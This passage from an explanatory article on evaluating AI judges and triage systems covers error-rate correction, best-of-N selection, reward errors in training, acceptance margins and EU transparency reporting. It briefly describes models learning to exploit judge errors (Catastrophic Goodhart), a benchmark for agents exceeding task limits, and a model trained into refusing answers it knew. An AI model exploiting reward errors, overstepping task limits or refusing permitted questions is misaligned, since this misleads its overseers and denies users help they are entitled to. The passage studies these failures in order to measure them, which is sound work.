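The invented clinic's AI flags 4.2% of messages as emergencies. It catches 60% of emergencies and passes 96.36% of routine messages (96.4% after rounding), so the formula gives

π = (0.0420 + 0.9636 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.9636 − 1) = 0.0056 / 0.5636 ≈ 0.01

This is correct, because 100 of the 10,000 messages are emergencies. The second clinician flags 6.9% of messages, catches 95% of emergencies and passes 93.99% of routine messages, and the formula again gives 1%. But the formula gives only the total, so it can't show which messages are the 40 emergencies that the AI missed.

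The calculation gives an exact answer here because we know the AI's true error rates. A real evaluator has to estimate them from labelled items, and when cases are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity estimate. If the clinic estimated specificity at 95.8%, about half a point too low, the corrected rate would be zero, while an estimate of 97.0% would give 2.1%. Errors in the sensitivity estimate matter much less. Estimates of 50% and 70% would give corrected rates of 1.2% and 0.8%.

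Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, a review written for epidemiologists, give a formula for the uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + Se(1 − Se)π²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − π)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the clinic estimated the judge's sensitivity from the 200 emergencies in its enriched test set and its specificity from the 300 routine messages. The estimated share of emergencies among the messages the judge rated would be 1.0%, with a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from the 300 routine messages. To reduce the margin to one point, the panel would have to label more than 8,000 routine messages. It could estimate the share far more precisely by labelling a random sample of that size and counting the emergencies.

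Edwards and colleagues report a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true rate of zero. Most of the uncertainty arises because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV.

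Psychosis is even rarer in the messages that ChatGPT receives. The hypothetical detector described earlier flagged about 1,090 messages in every million, though the million contained only 100 real cases. The correction gives the true count of 100 if the evaluator knows that the detector wrongly flags 0.10% of other messages, but it gives a negative count if the evaluator thinks the rate is 0.11%.

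Correcting a judge's flag rate for false alarms gives a negative result whenever the judge flags fewer items than its estimated false alarms alone would produce, and researchers usually replace that result with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever it flagged less than 3.2% of pairs. That cutoff depended on only three errors. Replacing negative results with zero matters little when the true rate is 30%, but an evaluator who measured severe failures this way could report a real rate of 1% as zero.

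The correction fails for a judge that never flags anything. Its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so Se + Sp − 1 is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. The judge reports a defect rate of zero whether every conversation is defective or none is, so its output contains no information about the true rate. Substituting a sensitivity measured elsewhere doesn't help. Assuming a sensitivity of 20% and perfect specificity for the ordering agent's gate would give a corrected defect rate of 0 / 0.2, or zero, even though people had confirmed 23 defects.

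A failure rate of zero can still be informative if the judge has been shown to detect failures. Suppose a judge that catches 60% of failures and never raises a false alarm flags none of 100 conversations. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the share it would flag, and dividing by 0.6 gives an upper bound of 5% on the true failure rate. Zhang and colleagues' gate had caught none of the known defects, so its clean record could not support such an estimate. An evaluator who sees a failure rate of zero should therefore check whether the judge has ever caught a real failure.

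A judge that flags some replies can be almost as uninformative as one that flags none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable whenever Se + Sp is close to 1. It also points out that reusing error rates measured on one model's outputs assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on another's. Afrasyab's study gives reason to doubt that assumption, because GPT-5.5 appeared to favour its own replies. The same problem arises if a new model's failures are subtler than the old one's.

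*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of their task. Its AI judge flags too many violations, so the paper sensibly uses the violations that software can verify and the judge's uncorrected violation rate as its main results, and gives the corrected rate as an additional check.

### When a judge chooses the output

Besides using the judge to measure a system, a developer can use it to choose what users see. In *best-of-N* sampling, a model writes N answers and the user gets the one the judge scores highest. Selecting answers this way can make a very rare error common.

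Suppose a judge is right about 999 of every 1,000 outputs but ranks the other one, which is dangerous, above all the sound ones. If the model writes N independent answers, the user receives a dangerous one whenever at least one of them is of that kind:

1 − 0.999^N

The chance of a misjudgement is 0.1% for a single answer, 1.6% for the best of 16, 9.5% for the best of 100, and 63% for the best of 1,000. The judge is the same in every case, with a 99.9% agreement rate on randomly chosen outputs.

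If the judge instead ranked one sound output in 1,000 below all the others, almost nothing would change, because the system would send a different sound answer. Picking the top-ranked output makes overrated outputs more common among the answers sent and filters out underrated ones, so a judge that tends to be lenient is particularly risky here.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version of this result. They measure a judge by its average squared error, ε², which is the average of (judge's score − true score)² over the outputs that the model normally writes. Their theorem says that however small ε is, there are cases in which the answer chosen by best-of-N is worse than a good alternative by at least roughly

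√(N × ε²)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The loss in these cases grows with the number of answers, although the judge's average error stays the same.

For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.0001, so the typical error is only 0.01. That error could come entirely from overrating one output in 100 by 0.1, because 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. The highest-scored of 100 outputs would then be an overrated one 63% of the time. The same average error could also come entirely from one output in 10,000 that deserves 0 but that the judge scores at 1. The highest-scored of 10,000 outputs would then usually be one of these.

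The theorem describes the worst case. A judge whose errors were small on every output would cause little loss, and writing more answers makes it more likely that one of them is good. Huang and colleagues show that the best number of answers balances this benefit against the loss from the judge's errors. In their experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with the number of answers and then fell. They also propose a different selection method that limits how far the system can favour answers the model would rarely write, and its performance doesn't keep getting worse as the number of answers grows.

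Evaluators can't tell from a judge's average error whether it makes many small errors or a few severe ones. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a limit on the loss from best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The limit depends on the judge's largest error instead of its average one. Large errors are hard to find in a random sample, but best-of-N can help. An evaluator can generate 1,000 answers to each of a few dozen prompts, keep the top-scoring answer to each and ask experts to read them. If the judge overrates one output in 1,000 by enough to score it highest, about 63% of the answers kept will be overrated.

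### When a judge's errors shape training

Training a model on a judge's scores also favours overrated outputs, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well. Developers usually limit this by adding a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving too far from the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls only slowly as its size increases. Some models can then earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original. The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, so their theorem describes a risk for future rewards. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that,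 under certain conditions, a stricter penalty would prevent the reward from being inflated without limit.

Many errors in a reward do no damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified form of training and sorted errors by whether they speed up or slow down the model's improvement:

- Harmful errors include giving a bad output a higher reward than the best one. Giving a bad output a middling reward can also be harmful if the model already writes it often, because the model may get stuck producing it.
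- An error is usually harmless if the output's mistaken reward is below the model's average, since training steers the model away from that output anyway. The exception is when the output is actually one of the best. Errors on outputs that the model almost never writes are also harmless.
- An error can be beneficial if it gives a low reward to a mediocre output that the model writes often, because this pushes the model towards something better.

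The usual measure of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. Shang and colleagues propose a *harm-aware accuracy*, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer still scores below the model's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and found that the new measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is a poor basis for approving a judge.

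In harm-aware accuracy, "harm" means slower improvement during training, not injury to people. Suppose a medical chatbot tells one patient in a million to ignore a stroke, and the judge approves. The measure would count the judge's error as harmless because it barely affects training, although the advice could kill the patient. Harm-aware accuracy therefore can't replace severity-weighted agreement.

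Shang and colleagues' proof that errors on rare outputs are harmless covers only a limited amount of training, so it does not contradict the arithmetic of best-of-N. For the proof to cover a training time T, the share of affected outputs must start below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as T increases. An output that starts at one in 1,000 may be rare enough for a short training run but far too common for a long one. Similarly, it hardly matters when picking the best of 16 outputs but usually wins when picking the best of 1,000.

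Strict errors, in which a judge rejects correct answers, are nearly harmless in best-of-N, but they can do serious damage in training if they are concentrated on one type of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 for an answer that the judge accepted, 0 for one that it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". One of the judges had a strict setting at which it accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer only 96% likely to be correct.

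Among the 750 training questions, the model, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former states' capitals that it could name before training, though it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers prevented it from answering "I don't know", it correctly named about 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

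To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's verdicts from a more lenient setting and changed only those on the 12 answers. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals it knew when all 12 were accepted, and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The two sets of verdicts differed on only 12 of the 750 questions, so they agreed on more than 98%. The model's overall rate of saying "I don't know" stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer watching that rate would have seen almost no sign of the difference.

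Isolated errors had much less effect. When a lenient judge accepted a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question but rarely made similar mistakes on new ones. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss of the category, because the judges rejected the same answers.

These experiments used small models and short factual answers. One attempt to repeat the finding on a task about refusing requests was inconclusive because the judges' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories. We therefore don't know whether a judge that wrongly rejected a few good answers about chest pain would teach a medical chatbot to stop answering questions about chest pain. Yue and Vance recommend counting the judge's rejections of correct answers by type of question before training, and the model's refusals by type afterwards. This takes little enough effort to be worth doing despite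 the uncertainty. The developer of a medical chatbot could also count both by severity, and count the judge's approvals of dangerous answers in the same way.

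## Setting the bar for acceptable agreement

Scoring emergencies and routine messages separately gives the clinic several figures, but someone still has to decide what results are acceptable. An evaluator should decide this before the test, because once the results are in, it is easy to find a rule that a favoured system passes.

### Four acceptance rules

The clinic could use any of these rules, with numbers chosen here to suit the example:

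- Overall agreement: the AI must agree with the panel at least as often as the second clinician does (94.0%).
- Weighted cost: the AI's errors must cost no more than the clinician's 1,095, counting a miss as 100 false alarms.
- Miss limit: the AI may miss at most ten of the 100 emergencies.
- Margin in each group: the AI may do at most 3 percentage points worse than the clinician on emergencies, and at most 3 points worse on routine messages.

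The table applies them to the invented AI, two rules that ignore the messages, and another invented AI that misses ten emergencies but never raises a false alarm.

| Rule | Invented AI | Everything routine | Everything an emergency | Ten misses, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | Pass (96.0%) | Pass (99.0%) | Fail (1.0%) | Pass (99.9%) |
| Weighted cost | Fail (4,360) | Fail (10,000) | Fail (9,900) | Pass (1,000) |
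| Miss limit | Fail (40) | Fail (100) | Pass (0) | Pass (10) |
| Margin in each group | Fail (35 points worse on emergencies) | Fail (95 points worse on emergencies) | Fail (94 points worse on routine messages) | Fail (5 points worse on emergencies) |

Under the overall agreement rule, an AI can make up to 600 errors of any kind and still pass. An AI that caught every emergency but raised 601 false alarms would fail, even though most clinics would prefer it to their own staff.

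The three worst candidates fail on weighted cost, but only because the clinic chose a high cost ratio. The invented AI would pass if the ratio were below the break-even value of 6.7. The miss limit works without a ratio, but it doesn't cover routine messages, so the clinic also needs a limit on false alarms.

The margin rule is the only one that rejects all four candidates, and some clinics would object to the last rejection. An AI with ten misses and no false alarms would save about 50 hours of checking but miss five more emergencies than the clinician. The rule can also block a good tradeoff in the other direction. An AI that caught every emergency but raised 900 false alarms would find five more emergencies than the clinician, with 61 extra false alarms for each. It would narrowly fail because it would be 3.1 points worse on routine messages. The clinic can avoid this by allowing a wider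 margin on routine messages than on emergencies. With that change, the margin rule is the best starting point when an AI takes over work from people, and the clinic can use weighted cost to choose among the systems that pass.

Some designs combine a weighted score with a hard limit. Clegg and colleagues describe a hypothetical pre-surgery assistant in which an AI judge compares one AI's summary of a patient's risks with summaries by AI specialists. Critical risks count for 30% of the score, so a summary that omitted a critical risk could still score about 80 out of 100 if it did well on everything else. The design therefore caps the total at 69 after such an omission and sends the case to a person.

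### Testing a margin

The margin applies to the AI's true miss rate, which a test can only estimate. Suppose the AI judges 300 emergencies and misses six (2.0%), while clinicians judge a different 300 and miss four (1.3%). The difference is 0.67 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 300 + 0.0133 × 0.9867 / 300) ≈ 1.04 points

The one-sided 95% upper limit on the difference is

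0.67 + 1.645 × 1.04 ≈ 2.4 points

The AI passes a 3-point margin because the limit is below 3, but it fails a 2-point margin. Failing means only that the test can't rule out the AI being more than 2 points worse. The formula is rough when there are so few misses, but a method designed for small counts gives a limit of 2.6 points, which leads to the same two results.

An evaluator should not replace this test with a search for a statistically significant difference, because a study with few enough cases will rarely find one. If the AI missed four of 20 emergencies and the clinicians missed one of 20, the difference would not be significant, but its upper confidence limit would be about 32 percentage points.

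A 3-point margin is large compared with the clinicians' miss rate, which was only 1.3% of emergencies. An AI that was truly 3 points worse would miss more than three times as many. At the clinic, that would mean three more missed patients in every 10,000 messages, and the people who set the margin should see it in those terms. Tighter margins need much bigger tests. If the AI and the clinicians both had a true miss rate of 1.5%, each would have to judge about 460 emergencies for the AI to have an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 1,800 with a 1-point margin.

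The calculation changes if the AI and the clinicians judge the same 300 emergencies. Cases that both miss cancel out, so the uncertainty depends on the number that only the AI misses (b) and the number that only the clinicians miss (c):

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If the AI and the clinicians miss none of the same emergencies, b is 6 and c is 4, and the upper limit stays at 2.4 points. If the AI misses all four of the emergencies that the clinicians miss, plus two more, b is 2 and c is 0. The limit then falls to about 1.4 points, so the AI also passes the 2-point margin. That pass is not secure, because the formula is unreliable when only two emergencies are missed by one side alone. An exact upper limit on the share of emergencies that only the AI misses is about 2.1%, just above the margin. Testing both on the same cases is still the better design, because it removes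 the risk that one side gets easier patients by chance.

### A symptom checker that failed its own limits

In *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) made under-triage of urgent cases one of their three main measures. They work for Verily, whose Personal Health Assistant asks people about their symptoms and recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. They tested one fixed version of it in conversations with 772 invented patients, each played by an AI. Panels of five physicians judged the same cases without seeing the assistant's advice.

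The researchers set a limit for each kind of error before the analysis. The assistant would pass only if the upper end of its 95% interval fell below the limit.

| Error | Limit | Result | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case under-triaged | 5% | 28 of 406 (6.9%) | 4.6% to 9.8% | Fail |
| Non-urgent case sent to self-care | 15% | 56 of 305 (18.4%) | 14.2% to 23.2% | Fail |
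| Non-urgent or self-care case over-triaged | 30% | 40 of 364 (11.0%) | 8.0% to 14.7% | Pass |

The assistant agreed with the panel on 646 of 770 cases (84%), a figure that does not reveal the two failures. Requiring the whole interval to fall below the limit makes the test much stricter than it looks. With 406 urgent cases, the assistant could miss at most 11 (2.7%) and still pass. The researchers estimated that the study had only about 71% power across the three measures, so an assistant that performed as well as they planned for could still easily fail one of them.

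Their limit on over-triage addresses the objection that a system can avoid every miss by calling everything urgent. But the 11.0% over-triage rate combines two groups with very different rates. The assistant over-triaged 17 of the 305 non-urgent cases (5.6%) and 23 of the 59 self-care cases (39%). If three quarters of the people without an urgent problem needed only self-care, the combined rate would be about 31%, just above the limit. A limit on over-triage should therefore apply to each group separately, or to the mix of patients the system will serve.

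### People miss severe cases too

One objection to a strict miss limit is that it may hold an AI to a higher standard than anyone applies to people. Individual physicians in the Verily study under-triaged between 0% and 16% of urgent cases, so some would have failed the 5% limit. Those figures probably understate how often the physicians under-triaged, because their own votes helped set the reference labels. Patwardhan and colleagues based the limit on trauma care guidance and published studies of triage, not on how their physicians performed.

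The objection is a good reason to measure human performance instead of assuming it. The comparison should use the same cases and, as far as possible, normal working conditions. It should also include enough people to show how much they vary, because an AI could pass when compared with one physician and fail when compared with another.

But human performance can't be the only standard either. At the Istanbul hospital where nurses missed 81 of 129 critical children, an AI that missed 80 would have met that standard. A clinic in that position should also set an absolute limit on missed critical cases. If neither the staff nor the AI can meet it, choosing between them won't solve the clinic's problem.

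A relative standard can also become looser over time. Suppose the clinic replaces its AI every year and accepts each new one if its miss rate is at most 3 percentage points higher than the last one's. Starting from the clinician's 5%, the miss rate could reach 17% after four approvals. The clinic can prevent this by comparing each new AI with the original human benchmark.

### Clear cases and disputed cases

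Experts may disagree about which cases are severe, and an AI's result can depend on how the evaluator handles the disputed ones. In the Verily study, all five physicians agreed on 312 of the 406 urgent cases, and the assistant under-triaged three of those 312 (1.0%, with an upper confidence limit of 2.8%). It under-triaged 25 of the other 94 (27%). If a developer had tested only on the unanimous cases, the assistant would have met the 5% limit.

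It is hard to say how bad the 27% is. When one physician in five disagrees with the panel's label, the physicians' error rate on that case is 20%, and when two disagree it is 40%. So the assistant may have done about as well on these cases as a typical physician. Even so, if three physicians in five think somebody needs immediate care, that is a good reason to recommend it.

Evaluators should score clear and disputed cases separately and hold the AI to a different standard on each. An absolute limit on errors makes sense for clear cases, because there is little excuse for missing an emergency that every expert recognises. For disputed cases, evaluators should compare the AI with individual experts and check whether it errs more often towards less urgent care.

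The rule for breaking ties could also determine whether an assistant passes when the result is close. Patwardhan and colleagues resolved ties towards the more urgent label. Reversing that rule removed 13 cases from the urgent group and lowered the under-triage rate from 6.9% to 5.6%, though the assistant still failed.

### Sending severe cases to people

Organisations sometimes answer worries about severe errors by promising that a person will handle the severe cases. At the clinic, the AI would deal with routine messages and pass emergencies to a clinician, but the clinician would never see the 40 emergencies the AI missed.

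Catching the missed emergencies requires a trigger that doesn't depend on the AI's verdict. The keyword filter described earlier selected 5% of messages and found 80% of emergencies. It would send 32 of the 40 the AI missed to the clinician if its errors were unrelated to the AI's, and probably fewer in practice. Clegg and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their cap, which has no effect when the summary and the specialists omit the same risk.

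The clinic should apply its acceptance rule to the whole process, not just the AI. Even if 92 emergencies reached a clinician who recognised 95% of them, the process would catch only about 87. That is far better than the AI's 60, but it fails both the limit of ten misses and the 3-point margin.

### Under-triage rates with different meanings

A limit also needs a precise definition of the error. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of triage tools that real patients had used. The four studies that met its criteria had under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%.

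The lowest under-triage rate comes from a Canadian study that counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm (nine of 581, or 1.5%). The highest comes from a Finnish study in which the tool's advice was less urgent than a nurse's for 151 of 877 patients (17.2%). Yet the Finnish study classified 97.6% of the tool's advice as safe, because its definition of "safe" included many of those 151 cases. The Canadian tool would meet a 5% limit on under-triage and the Finnish tool would not, but the Finnish tool would meet a 5% limit on unsafe advice.

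When Alamoudi and colleagues recalculated the rates for three of the studies with a common cutoff, the results varied less. The combined under-triage rate was 5.9%, but the interval still ran from 0.8% to 32.6%, so differences in definition explain only part of the spread. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so the figures may not apply to chatbots. None of the studies followed patients over time to see whether bad advice had harmed them.

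The Canadian and Finnish rates also give under-triage as a share of all patients, whereas Verily's main measure gives it as a share of urgent cases. Dividing the Verily assistant's 28 urgent misses by all 770 cases would give 3.6%, which would appear to meet the bar. The invented clinic's AI has a miss rate of 40% when calculated over urgent cases, but 0.4% when calculated over all patients.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

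The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires them to report each system's accuracy, precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of violating content that the system caught). Very large platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language.

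The instructions for these figures don't require a breakdown by severity or by type of illegal content, although platforms must count their removals by type. A platform that uses one system for both terrorist content and fake reviews can therefore publish a single recall figure for both. Platforms don't have to report how accurate their human reviewers are, so readers may have no human benchmark.

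The instructions also ask for recall "for automatically removed content". This is confusing because recall depends on the violating content that the system left up, so a platform can measure recall only by sampling content it didn't remove.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that the law's term "accuracy" was vague, and that its literal meaning, the share of correct predictions, is unsuitable when one class is much larger than the other. A single accuracy figure also leaves a lot out. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were later confirmed as accurate. That figure covers false alarms, but not how much harmful content the system missed or whether the mistaken 2.4% were trivial.

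In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the information platforms have published under this duty essentially meaningless and argues that they should publish precision and recall. The 2024 template asks for both, but only for automated systems, and lets platforms describe their own methods of calculation.

Better templates won't help much if the data are unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use the new template, from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. A modest improvement would be to require platforms to report recall for a few of the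 most harmful categories already in the template, such as child sexual abuse material, and to have auditors check the samples used to estimate it.

### What a published agreement claim should state

Anyone who publishes an agreement rate between an AI and people should also state:

- who set the reference labels, whether they had seen the AI's answers, and how often they disagreed
- how many severe cases the test contained, and where they came from
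- the number of misses and false alarms at each level of severity, for the AI and for people, with definitions and denominators
- whether the people judged the same cases as the AI, and under what conditions
- the limits or margins for passing, who chose them and when, and the confidence limit for each result
- separate results for clear and disputed cases
- the share of severe cases in the test and in ordinary use
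- the exact version and settings of the AI, and any human review that the results include
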